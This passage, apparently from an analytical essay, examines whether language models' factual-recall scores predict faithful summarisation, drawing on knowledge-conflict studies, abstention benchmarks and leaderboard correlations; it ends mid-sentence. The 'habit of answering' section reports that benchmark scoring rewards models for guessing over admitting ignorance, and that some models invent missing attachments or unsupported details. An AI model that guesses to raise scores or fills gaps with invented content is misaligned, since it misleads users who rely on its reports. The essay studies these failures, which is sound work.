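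In all these cases, the reader has the document but summarizes it unfaithfully because they lack background knowledge. Knowledge also helps with sentences that contain no specialist terms. In one of Ilić and Gignac's reading tests, a man moves a couch from the garage to the backyard to create space, and the reader must decide whether the garage or the backyard is small. The text doesn't state the answer, so the reader has to know why people move furniture.

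*Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text* (Recht and Leslie, 1988) is the best-known evidence from people. Recht and Leslie divided 64 American junior high school pupils into four groups by reading ability and knowledge of baseball, and gave them an account of half an inning to read. The pupils then re-enacted the events with figures on a model field, retold the story and summarised it. Knowledge of baseball made a large difference to how well they did and reading ability made little, so poor readers who knew the game did better than good readers who did not.

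The experiment supports a link between knowledge and comprehension, but the link between comprehension and closed-book scores is much weaker. The pupils had to remember what they had read, whereas a model can refer back to the document while it writes. More importantly, the knowledge that helped was about the subject of the passage. SimpleQA Verified includes a question about when Mohammed Racim was born, but knowing that date doesn't help a model summarize a baseball report or a bank's accounts. Readers most often need common knowledge, such as units, abbreviations and the ordinary meanings of words. A weak model may lack some of it, but leading models probably all have it, and they differ mainly on facts that few documents require.

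Merullo and colleagues' edit of OLMo-2 7B, described in the previous section, is close to a version of the baseball experiment for models. It removed knowledge from one model rather than comparing readers who know a lot with readers who know little. Accuracy on questions with a source text fell only slightly, which is hard to explain if reading depends heavily on obscure facts. However, the questions had short answers and the edit left common facts largely intact, so the loss might be larger for a summary of a specialist's notes. A closer equivalent to Recht and Leslie's design would test models on documents from fields they know well and fields they know badly, matched for length and difficulty.

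### The habit of answering

Finally, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, 2025) argues that models keep guessing when they lack the answer because most influential benchmarks, like plain accuracy, score "I don't know" no better than a wrong answer. If two models have identical knowledge and each has a 10% chance of guessing correctly on each of 100 questions, the one that guesses will score about ten points more than the one that admits ignorance. Developers who select for high scores will therefore select the model that guesses.

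Like Wei and colleagues, Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers, but they also want each test to state the confidence threshold *t* above which answering raises the expected score. A wrong answer would then lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points, or three points for a threshold of 75%.

Giving some credit for abstention also helps, but how much it helps depends on how much credit is given. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asks for three facts about a person or thing and awards up to three points, with one point for abstaining. A model still scores better by answering if it would get more than one of the three facts right on average.

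If training teaches a model to guess, it should also guess when a user asks for a figure that the document omits, or when a tool returns no data. Anthropic gives this kind of explanation for why Claude Mythos 5 recalls more but also invents missing attachments more often. But guessing can explain only some unfaithful summaries. A model can also drop a qualifier, turning "may have studied in Paris" into "studied in Paris", or misread the document and give a painter someone else's birth date, even though the correct information is there.

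Jung and Gonen (2026) tested whether abstention is a general tendency in *PHANTOMBENCH*. They built more than 62,000 names of things that do not exist by recombining parts of real names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". They kept only names that never appear in a collection of over 2.3 trillion tokens. They asked models whether each thing exists, what it means, and when and where it began. Their hallucination rate is the share of questions on which a model did not abstain. Among the six models that took the full test, the rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

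The models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on common real ones, so part of their success probably comes from a general readiness to decline. That readiness far from fully explains their success, because abstention on invented names correlated much more strongly with abstention on very rare real names (0.755) than on common ones (0.322). Most of the models could tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones to some extent, and treated very rare real names much like invented ones.

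Both correlations come from 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, but only eight models. If some question types draw more abstentions than others for every kind of name, that alone would raise the correlations. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to abstain on 2.8% of questions about whether an invented term exists, but on 35% of questions about what such a term means. Someone who asks a model to summarise a document or report a search result usually assumes that the information is there, so the 35% figure is probably the better guide to that kind of work. Jung and Gonen did not give the models any documents, so they did not test whether the results for invented names also hold for missing passages.

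Jung and Gonen checked 64 responses that counted as abstentions and found that 17% still contained false or invented information about something related. For example, a model might correctly report that a document gives no sales figure, then add an unsupported remark about the market.

The results for larger models do not fit easily with the idea that one capability drives both recall and faithfulness. When asked where an invented event or other named thing was located, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 failed to abstain 4% of the time, and the 70-billion-parameter version failed 36% of the time. Qwen 3 improved with size up to 14 billion parameters, but its failure rate on the same questions then rose from 16% to 43% at 32 billion. Larger models generally remember more, yet these were more likely to describe things that do not exist. If a habit of guessing does link recall tests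 to faithfulness, the relevant score is how often a model answers when it should abstain, and a model with excellent recall accuracy can do badly on that.

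## The case that strong memory gets in the way of faithful reading

If the museum report misprints Mohammed Racim's birth year, a model that never learned the year will probably copy the misprint, while one that knows it may write the true year, which is unfaithful to the report. A model that remembers more facts has more chances to make such substitutions, so better recall might lower faithfulness. If models do this often, a high score on SimpleQA Verified would be a reason to trust a model's summaries less.

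### The knowledge-conflict experiment

Most of the evidence comes from knowledge conflicts, cases in which the supplied material contradicts what the model would say from memory. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, developed a way to create them automatically. With one of their items, the experiment in its usual form runs as follows:

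1. Ask the model, without a document, "Who did US fight in world war 1?" Suppose it answers "Germany". This is its memory answer.
2. Take a passage that contains this answer, such as "The United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917", and replace every mention of Germany with another name, here Taiwan.
3. Give the model the altered passage and ask the question again.
4. Classify the reply. "Germany" follows memory, "Taiwan" follows the context, and any other answer follows neither.

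In their version of the test, Longpre and colleagues did not ask the model to answer without a passage. They kept the items that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, so it may have copied some of those answers from the passage without having memorized them. In later studies, the model usually answers from memory first.

The memorisation ratio summarises the results. If *p*ₒ is the share of replies that give the original answer and *p*ₛ the share that give the substitute,

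$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

A model that gives the original answer 30 times in 100, the substitute 50 times and something else 20 times has a ratio of 30/80, or 37.5%. A model that gives the original 3 times, the substitute 5 times and something else 92 times has the same ratio, although it reports the passage correctly only 5 times in 100. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a low ratio can also mislead, because the model may simply never have known the original answer.

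Models often give replies that match neither the passage nor their memory. Longpre and colleagues looked at 40 such replies and found that in nearly half, the model had made up an answer that was not in the passage. In one case, they had edited the passage to say that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile" instead of "The Crazy Chicken", and the model answered "the oiled bird". A conflict between passage and memory can therefore make a model unfaithful even when it doesn't fall back on what it remembers.

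### What the early studies found

Longpre and colleagues trained models from Google's T5 family to answer questions from retrieved passages, then tested them. On questions whose answers had appeared in that training, the memorisation ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. This is the classic evidence that larger models rely more on memory when it conflicts with a passage. But within a single model, the ratio was 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in the training and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. Much of the memorisation therefore seems to have come from the question-answering training.

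The ratio also depended on the passages used in training. Models trained on less relevant passages ignored the altered passage more often, presumably because the training passages had been little help. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports ratios below 3.6% on one set of questions and 8.5% on another for a model trained with several passages per question. Developers can evidently change how much a model relies on its context through training, so the ratio doesn't depend only on how much the model knows.

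Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, measured how firmly a model remembers each fact. They asked each question in seven paraphrased forms, without a document, and put the answers that agreed into groups. If group *i* contains *Nᵢ* of the *n* answers, the memory strength is

$$S=\sum_i\frac{N_i}{n}\log\frac{N_i}{n}$$

Seven identical answers give the maximum of 0, six identical answers and one different answer give −0.41, and seven different answers give −1.95. Li and colleagues then showed the model a sentence that contradicted its answer from memory, and asked it to choose between its original answer, the new one and "uncertain".

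They did this with six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. After filtering, each model had just over 900 questions from PopQA, a dataset with many obscure subjects, and 1,000 to 1,170 from Natural Questions, whose subjects are better known. Every model gave its memory answer more often when its memory was stronger. GPT-4 gave its memory answer on 50% of the Natural Questions items but only 13% of the PopQA items. When Li and colleagues added two paraphrases of the same statement, GPT-4's rate on Natural Questions fell from 50% to 11%.

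### Whether larger models follow memory more

*Memory vs. Context?*, a more recent paper, tested 31 open models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. It used 47,299 prompts about the capitals of 218 countries, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Another 1,928 prompts covered athletes' sports, book authors, company headquarters and founders, and official languages. Averaged over the six kinds of fact, the models gave the answer from memory (Warsaw in this example) 24% of the time. Larger models tended to do so more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between model size and the rate of memory answers.

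Part of that trend arises because small models recall fewer facts. Even when nothing in the prompt conflicted with the right answer, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in the test, so they had no remembered answer to give in place of the prompt's. The share of memory answers is roughly *k* × *r*, where *k* is the share of facts the model can recall and *r* is the share of those on which it gives the remembered answer despite the prompt. If *k* rises from 20% to 60% while *r* stays at 30%, memory answers rise from 6% to 18%, even though the model is no more likely to override the prompt on a fact it can recall. The correlation with size was strongest for book authors and company founders (0.81 for each) and weakest for capitals (0.48) and official languages (0.43), which all but the smallest models can mostly recall.

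Small models can also look faithful when they are only repeating a word. When the prompt stated that a wrong city was the capital, the smallest Pythia model preferred that city to the real capital 96% of the time. When the prompt stated that the wrong city was *not* the capital, the model still preferred it 97% of the time. For the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, the figure fell from 51% to 9%. The smallest model was therefore favoring the city named in the prompt whether or not the prompt called it the capital, and some of the disagreement with the prompt in larger models may go along with better reading.

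The most important result for document work is that all 31 models followed the context more often when a fluent passage of about 120 tokens replaced the single false sentence. Qwen3 32B went from 48% to 94%, and the base version of Qwen3 8B from 39% to 97%. With a passage, the base Qwen3 models followed the context 95% to 97% of the time at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, so the effect of size almost disappeared. The three Ministral Instruct models had the lowest rates, 71% to 76%, and the middle-sized one had the highest of the three.

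These percentages depend heavily on the prompt's wording, so no single figure is a fixed trait of a model. Qwen3 14B never preferred the memorised capital in the standard question format, but preferred it 95% of the time when the prompt ended "Of course, the capital of Poland is" or the equivalent for another country. All the models also received plain text without chat formatting and could write only ten tokens, too few for a reasoning model to reason.

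Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, also found that larger models tend to follow the context less. They tested 18 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters on nearly 66,000 false statements of belief, such as "My professor believes the capital of France is London." However, they did not ask the models to report those statements. A model that still names Paris as the capital after reading about the professor's belief has not misreported anything, so this result is more relevant to gullibility than to context faithfulness.

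### Well-known facts and knowledgeable models

Even if a document is less likely to override the facts a model remembers well, it does not follow that models that know more are less faithful than models that know less. Someone who uses recall scores to choose between models needs evidence for this second claim.

An invented example with 100 conflicting passages shows why:

| | Model that knows little | Model that knows a lot |
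|---|---|---|
| Weakly remembered facts | 80 | 20 |
| Follows memory on | 10% of them (8) | 5% of them (1) |
| Strongly remembered facts | 20 | 80 |
| Follows memory on | 40% of them (8) | 10% of them (8) |
| Memory answers in total | 16 | 9 |

Both models are more likely to answer from memory, against the document, when their recall of a fact is strong, yet the model with better recall gives fewer answers from memory. If it answered from memory as often as the other model does on each kind of fact, it would give 34 such answers. The outcome depends on how each model was trained to use documents, which a closed-book test does not measure.

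Li and colleagues' six models include cases of this. Claude 3.5 had strong memory on average but chose its memory answer on only 2% of the Natural Questions items. Llama 3.2 3B had the weakest memory of the six but chose its memory answer on 26%, more than any other model except GPT-4. Claude 3.5 chose "uncertain" 42% of the time, so it was not simply accepting the statement. That reply fails to report a clear sentence, but it makes no claim unsupported by the sentence.

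The claim about facts has exceptions too. *Memory vs. Context?* estimates how well models know a country's capital from how often the country's name appears in ordinary text. Pythia 12B gave the memorised capital for 11% of prompts about the least-mentioned tenth of countries and 75% of prompts about the most-mentioned tenth. For Qwen3 14B the figures were 2% and 0.3%. Only 17 of the 31 models clearly showed the expected pattern of giving the memorised capital more often for countries mentioned more often, perhaps because newer models have trained on so much text that they know even the rarely mentioned capitals well. The kind of fact also matters. *From Internal Conflict to Contextual Adaptation of Language Models* (2024) found that context changes a model's answer more easily for facts that stay the same than for facts that change over time or that people dispute.

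Even if a model is more likely to misreport a document that contradicts a fact it recalls strongly, a high closed-book score is little reason to worry. On tests such as SimpleQA Verified, models score higher by recalling more obscure facts. On PopQA, GPT-4 abandoned its remembered answer much more often when the subject was obscure than when it was well known, so the extra facts that raise a model's score are probably the ones a document overrides most easily.

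The best recent evidence on whether strong memory gets in the way of a model's faithful reading comes from Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*. They tested 39 models and model settings, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, with instructions to answer only from the passage. In one part of the test, models answered the same 791 questions from an original passage and from a counterfactual one, which contradicts the real facts. Every model did worse on the counterfactual passages. Gemma 4 31B answered 85.5% of the questions correctly from the original passages and 42.1% from the counterfactual ones, where no model scored above 55%.

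If knowing more made models less faithful, larger models should have done worse on the altered passages. They mostly did better, or about as well:

| Model | Original passage | Counterfactual passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86% | 35% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, without thinking | 76% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, without thinking | 88% | 53% |
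| Qwen3.5 27B, without thinking | 89% | 47% |

On the altered passages, the smallest Llama model kept 29% of its accuracy on the originals, and the 70-billion-parameter model kept 40%. Better comprehension in the larger model might hide a stronger tendency to answer from memory, but comparing each model with its own original score does not reveal one.

The drop between the two kinds of passage is still large, and memory is the most obvious explanation. But Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of the wrong replies gave the real-world answer, so some may be misreadings or inventions like "the oiled bird". Altering a passage can also make the answer harder to find. When Longpre and colleagues asked people to mark the answer in each passage, people marked the intended one in 91% of the originals but 82% of the altered versions.

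### When the answer is missing or the sources disagree

A document can also leave gaps that a model could fill from memory, without contradicting what the model remembers. *FaithEval*, a benchmark by Ming and colleagues, tests three kinds of difficult context. The examples below come from *aiXamine* (2025) and *Thomson* (2026), both of which use the benchmark to evaluate models.

| Context | Example | Faithful reply | How memory could interfere |
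|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | A passage states that wood is magnetic | An answer that accepts the premise | The model answers that wood is not magnetic |
| Unanswerable | A passage has 2009 figures for people who drive alone but only 2015 figures for carpoolers, and the question is which group was larger in 2009 | "Unknown" | The model supplies the missing figure |
| Inconsistent | Two documents give different names for a character | A report of the conflict | The model picks the name it remembers |

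Only the counterfactual items require the model to set aside something it knows. In the other two kinds, memory is one of several possible sources of error. A model that names the larger group in 2009 may remember the figure, but it may also be guessing or comparing figures from different years. In the inconsistent items, a model may take the first name it finds and never notice the second. *Thomson* uses 2,400 unanswerable items and 1,500 inconsistent ones, so a score on those two parts alone mostly reflects whether a model notices gaps and contradictions. Bang and colleagues report that, on the full benchmark, models struggle with all three kinds and often rely on common knowledge in the counterfactual items.

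To separate remembering from guessing, Zhang and colleagues made a second passage for each question that lacked the key information, then counted how often the model still gave the true answer. A few of those answers may be lucky guesses, but most presumably come from memory. Every model gave some such answers, and in most model families the larger models gave more. This is the best recent support for the idea that more knowledge leads to more unfaithful answers, and it does not depend on false passages.

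The share of unsupported answers, right or wrong, does not change as consistently with model size. Llama 3.1 answered 49% of the questions whose passages were insufficient at 8 billion parameters and 29% at 70 billion. Without its thinking mode, Qwen3 answered 48% at 0.6 billion parameters, 18% at 8 billion and 34% at 32 billion. A larger model may fill more gaps from memory but invent less, so its total number of unfaithful answers can rise or fall.

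### How much everyday unfaithfulness conflict can explain

Most documents do not contain planted falsehoods. When the text agrees with what the model has learned, memory can interfere only through a misleading association, such as one between a description and the wrong person. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied such errors in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

They suppose that a prompt activates a right association and a tempting one. Let π be how common each was in training and *q* how confidently each leads to its answer. If the rest of the prompt does not change the balance between the two associations, the odds of the tempting answer over the right one are at least roughly

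$$\frac{\pi_{\text{tempting}}}{\pi_{\text{right}}}\times\frac{q_{\text{tempting}}}{q_{\text{right}}}$$

A document can shift the odds toward the right answer, but the shift has to be large enough to outweigh the model's training. If the *q* values are equal and the tempting association was 20 times as common in training, a passage that shifts the odds a hundredfold leaves the right answer ahead by 5 to 1. A vague passage that shifts them only tenfold leaves the tempting answer ahead by 2 to 1. Hu and colleagues could not observe the training data or inner workings of the models they tested, so their experiments check whether the models' behaviour fits this account, not whether frequency causes the errors.

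The main test has 2,925 questions. Each describes a scientist in terms that fit two people, adds a fact that rules one of them out, and asks which person it is. Four models, each at two levels of reasoning, had error rates between 2.5% and 37.2% when they were given only the two names. They made many of these errors despite being able to recall the facts they needed. With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered separate questions about both decisive facts on 76% of the items, but chose the wrong scientist on 19% of those.

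When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, the highest error rate fell to 3.4%, and six of the eight model settings made no errors. The same associations were still in the weights, but they had little effect once the prompt contained the facts. This result is a better guide to how models handle ordinary documents, which mostly agree with what the model has learned, than a passage about a war with Taiwan.

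It does not entirely rule out interference from associations. Hu and colleagues also wrote 500 questions about everyday choices, in which the prompt contains everything the model needs but also a cue that points to a wrong answer. One of their illustrations asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. Error rates on the 500 questions ranged from 3.6% to 36.4% across four models. Because the questions were designed to mislead models and ask for a decision rather than a report, these rates reveal little about how often summaries go wrong.

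The errors seem to come from particular links, such as the one between a person and a prize, rather than from simply knowing more about a subject. In the scientist questions, every model setting made fewer mistakes when the wrong person was the more famous of the two. A recall score does not count these particular links.

A simple calculation limits how much conflict can explain. Let *d* be the share of summaries whose source contradicts something the model remembers, *m* the share of those in which the model writes what it remembers, and *u* the share of all summaries that are unfaithful for any reason. Direct conflict can then account for at most

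$$\frac{d\times m}{u}$$

of the unfaithful summaries. If 2% of documents contain a conflict, the model follows memory in a tenth of those, and 10% of all its summaries are unfaithful, conflict explains at most 2% of the unfaithful ones. If 10% of documents contain a conflict and the model follows memory in half of those, the limit is 50%. None of these studies measured *d* for ordinary documents. To estimate it, a researcher could turn the claims in a sample of real documents into questions, ask the model those questions without the documents, and count the contradictions.

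For most material, *d* is probably small. A patient's notes, the minutes of a meeting or a company's internal accounts contain facts that a model has rarely seen, so it has no conflicting answer in memory. Many common errors, such as dropping a qualifier or mixing up two people on the same page, also involve no conflicting memory. A model can add a true detail that the document omits, as Zhang and colleagues' results with insufficient passages suggest, but summarizing rarely requires it to fill a gap the way a direct question does.

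The risk is greater when facts have changed since the model's training, such as when a news report names a new office-holder or champion, a new edition of a manual changes a setting, or a revised contract changes a price. Facts that change over time are harder to correct through context than facts that stay the same. Someone who uses a model to summarise news or revised documents therefore has more reason to check for outdated facts than someone summarising private records, even if the model has an excellent recall score.

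## Do the two kinds of score rise together across models?

If one general capability drives both recall and faithfulness, scores on the two kinds of test should correlate positively across many models. If memorized facts interfere with faithful reporting, the correlation should be negative. If recall and faithfulness are separate capabilities, their scores should be almost uncorrelated among models of similar strength.

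No published study appears to measure this exact correlation. *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, by Jiang, Lu and colleagues, comes closest. It tested 37 Chinese and American models in Chinese for factual hallucinations, which contradict reality, and faithful hallucinations, which depart from the context. Most models were better at avoiding the second kind, but that doesn't show whether the models that did best on one kind also did best on the other. The correlations below are therefore calculated from published scores.

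### Fifteen models on the FACTS tests

The most direct comparison comes from Cheng and colleagues, who ran the same 15 commercial models on all four FACTS tests. These are their scores for recall (Parametric), document work (Grounding) and questions with a search engine (Search), in order of recall:

| Model | Parametric | Grounding | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 69.0 | 83.8 |
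| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 74.2 | 63.9 |
| Grok 4 | 58.6 | 54.7 | 75.3 |
| o3 | 57.1 | 36.2 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 69.6 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.5 | 45.6 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.2 | 50.0 | 62.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.2 | 54.8 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7 | 69.9 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6 | 62.1 | 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 29.0 | 61.8 | 74.5 |
| o4-mini | 20.5 | 29.3 | 66.2 |
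| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.4 | 56.1 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 58.3 | 67.9 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.8 | 43.1 | 67.3 |

The usual measure of whether two columns rise together is Pearson's correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. With *x* for the Parametric score, *y* for the Grounding score and a bar for the average,

$$r=\frac{\sum(x-\bar x)(y-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum(x-\bar x)^2\,\sum(y-\bar y)^2}}$$

The averages are 40.1 for Parametric and 55.6 for Grounding. Gemini 3 Pro is 36.3 points above the first and 13.4 above the second, so it adds about 484 to the top of the fraction. o3 is 17.0 points above the first but 19.4 below the second, so it takes away about 330. Over all 15 models,

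$$r=\frac{1143}{\sqrt{5162\times2371}}\approx0.33$$

The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.22 to 0.72. With only 15 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.51 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, is 0.28.

These results fit poorly with a very strong correlation in either direction, since 0.9 and −0.5 are both well outside the interval. The correlation could still be moderately positive, zero or slightly negative.

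A buyer who chose between two of these models by recall would get the one that does better on documents in 62 of the 105 possible pairs, or 59%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Recall is even less useful for predicting the document score itself. On the best-fitting straight line, ten more points on Parametric correspond to 2.2 more on Grounding, and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of about 12.8 points. Guessing the average Grounding score for every model would give 13.0.

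Some of the reversals are large. o3 scores 41 points higher than GPT-5 mini on recall and 22 points lower on documents. Gemini 3 Pro scores 13.2 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Parametric and 5.2 points lower on Grounding. The margins of error on those two Grounding scores are about 2 points each, so chance in which questions were sampled is unlikely to explain the 5.2-point gap. In other pairs, the two scores move together. GPT-5.1 scores 12.6 points lower than GPT-5 on Parametric and 19.6 points lower on Grounding.

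FACTS Grounding also fails responses that don't do what the user asked, so o3's score of 36.2 does not mean that it invents something in nearly two thirds of its answers.

Parametric and Search scores correlate at 0.50, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.80. A link is plausible because a model can score points on Search by answering from memory. However, the correlation falls to 0.27 without Gemini 3 Pro, which leads on both.

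Grounding scores only weakly predict Search scores, with a correlation of 0.18 (−0.37 to 0.63). Both tests give the model useful material, so if reading from the prompt were a single skill, this correlation should have been the highest of the three. It is the lowest, although the intervals are too wide to be sure of the order. FACTS Search may depend more on skill at searching than on careful reading.

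Among newer models, the top scorer on recall is still not the top scorer on documents. The newsletter The Aggregate Digest reported that, in March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the live FACTS leaderboards for recall (78.9%) and search (85.6%), while GPT-5.2 led the one for documents (76.2%).

### Few models and few developers

With only 15 models, leaving one out can change the correlation a lot. Leaving out o3 raises the Parametric–Grounding correlation from 0.33 to 0.48, and leaving out o4-mini lowers it to 0.21. No single omission makes it negative or strong.

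Also, only four developers made the 15 models, and models from one developer often share training data and methods, so the 15 results are not independent evidence. Google's three models all score between 69 and 74 on Grounding, while their Parametric scores range from 31 to 76. Differences between developers account for about half the variance in Grounding scores and about a quarter of the variance in Parametric scores.

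Subtracting each developer's average from its models' scores removes the differences between developers, and the remaining scores have a correlation of 0.24. Among OpenAI's six models alone, the correlation is 0.18. So the weak overall result does not hide a strong link within each company's models, though this check is rough because there are so few models per company.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 are the two judges for FACTS Grounding, and they also finished second and third on it. A judge may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. But the correlation is 0.34 without these two models, practically the same as with them, so inflated scores for their own answers can't explain why it is low.

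### Replacing the recall test

The same document scores can also be compared with recall scores from a different test. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues' live AA-Omniscience page listed accuracy for all 15 models except Claude Opus 4.1. Many models appear there several times with different reasoning settings, which greatly affect accuracy. GPT-5.2 answered 29% of the questions correctly without reasoning and 44% at its highest setting.

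If we use the highest accuracy listed for each version, AA-Omniscience accuracy correlates with FACTS Grounding at 0.43, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.78. This is slightly higher than 0.33 but leads to the same conclusion. The two estimates are not independent, because they use the same models and the same Grounding scores.

The two recall tests correlate at 0.77, which is high, but a model can still rank quite differently on them. Claude Opus 4.5 is second of the 14 models on AA-Omniscience and ninth on FACTS Parametric. The gap may come partly from different settings and partly from the questions. AA-Omniscience covers professional fields such as law and medicine, while FACTS Parametric covers things that ordinary users look up. A buyer who relied on recall scores would therefore first have to decide which test to trust.

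### Replacing the document test

Vectara has two tests of faithfulness, and they point in opposite directions.

The first, FaithJudge, uses a judge model that has examples of hallucinations marked by human annotators to work from. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* explains that Vectara built it because of the limitations of existing automatic detectors. It covers summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of structured data. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates for 12 models, nine of which have a matching version on the AA-Omniscience page:

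| Model | AA-Omniscience accuracy | FaithJudge hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.0% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 0528 | 31.0% | 9.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3% | 16.1% |
| Grok 3 | 28.3% | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.1% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.2% | 11.9% |
| o3-mini, high | 21.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 19.7% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.9% | 16.4% |

The correlation between recall and hallucination rate is −0.58, meaning that models with better recall tended to give more faithful answers. Of these comparisons, this one gives the strongest support for the idea of one general capability. However, it covers nine older models, the interval runs from −0.90 to 0.13, and the correlation shrinks to −0.33 without Gemini 2.5 Pro.

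The second test is Vectara's main leaderboard, which uses its own detection model on summaries. Vectara's announcement of the current version named some models that did well and some that did badly. It used a new and harder set of articles, so rates from the old leaderboard can't be added to these. Here they are beside the range of AA-Omniscience accuracies for the same models in different versions and reasoning settings:

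| Model | AA-Omniscience accuracy | Vectara hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47–56% | 13.6% |
| Grok 4 | 41% | Above 10% |
| GPT-5 | 28–41% | Above 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28–32% | Above 10% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31% | Above 10% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 16–22% | Above 10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24–33% | Not far above 3.3% |
| Mistral Large | 20–24% | Not far above 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14–18% | 3.3% |
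| IBM Granite 4 (small versions) | 4–9% | Not far above 3.3% |

Pairing each of the six models above 10% with each of the four near 3.3% gives 24 pairs. If the first six run at their highest reasoning settings, the model with better recall has the worse summaries in 20 to 23 of these pairs, depending on which versions of the other four are used. This appears to support the view that memory interferes with reading.

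This evidence is weaker than it looks because Vectara picked these models for being leaders or for having surprisingly poor results. It would have had little reason to mention a strong model with a middling rate, so its examples will exaggerate any pattern.

Vectara also describes the models above 10% as thinking models, which write out reasoning before they answer. Reasoning raised GPT-5.2's recall accuracy on AA-Omniscience by nearly 15 points. If it also leads models to add inferences to a summary, which Vectara's prompt forbids, it would raise both recall scores and hallucination rates, even if stored facts didn't interfere with summarizing. This is only a guess, but it fits the models named at least as well as interference from memory does.

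A larger problem is that the document tests rank models differently. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro came third and fourth of 15 on FACTS Grounding, yet both have hallucination rates above 10% on Vectara's leaderboard, where Gemini 3 Pro missed the top 25. Only FACTS Grounding penalises vague answers, so strong models may score better there by giving full answers and worse on Vectara's test because a full answer has more room for errors. If so, whether recall correlates positively or negatively with faithfulness depends on how the test defines a good summary.

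### Accuracy and hallucination rate

Everything so far has used recall accuracy. AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate, which reflects readiness to guess, needs its own comparison. It follows from accuracy and the net score:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{net score}}{100-\text{accuracy}}$$

In March 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 55.9% and a net score of 16, which means that it gave a wrong answer to about 90% (39.9/44.1) of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same accuracy, 55.3%, but a net score of 33, which puts its rate of wrong answers at about 50% on the same measure. A correlation based on accuracy misses this difference. If unfaithful summaries come from a habit of answering without knowing the answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro should summarise more faithfully.

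Gemini 3 Pro fits that idea, since it guesses very readily and its 13.6% on Vectara's summary test is a poor result, but one model can't establish a correlation. A model can also lead on recall and still guess often. Jackson and colleagues' page for August 2026 ranks Claude Fable 5 first, with 65% accuracy and a net score of 43, so it gave a wrong answer on roughly 63% of the questions it didn't get right.

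Missing values can also distort a comparison between two leaderboards. The March page gave hallucination rates of 0% for Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4 but listed no accuracy for either. If Opus 4.1 had given no wrong answers, its accuracy would equal its published net score of 4.8, meaning that it answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly. The zeros are almost certainly missing values, and including them in a correlation would wrongly count both models as never hallucinating.

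### Noisy tests

Random error in either test pulls a correlation toward zero. Suppose *R* is a test's reliability, the share of the variance between models that would reappear if someone repeated the test. Then

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\times\sqrt{R_x\times R_y}$$

Unreliable tests make the observed correlation weaker than the true one, an effect called attenuation. If the true correlation between recall and faithfulness is 0.6 and the tests have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.38.

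Short tests can be very noisy. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a reliability of 0.57 for ranking models on its 80-item benchmark, so even a perfectly reliable test of the same ability would be expected to correlate with the benchmark at only about 0.75.

FACTS Parametric and FACTS Grounding are each more than 20 times as long. Their published margins of error are much smaller than the differences between models, and imply reliabilities of about 0.99. Correcting for measurement error leaves the correlation at 0.33, so adding more questions of the same kind would not reveal a stronger correlation.

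But these margins cover only the luck of which questions were included. They leave out whatever is peculiar to a benchmark, such as its style of question or the taste of its judges. The correlation of 0.77 between the two recall tests is a better estimate of how well either one measures recall in general. If the equivalent figure for document tests were 0.6, the corrected correlation would be

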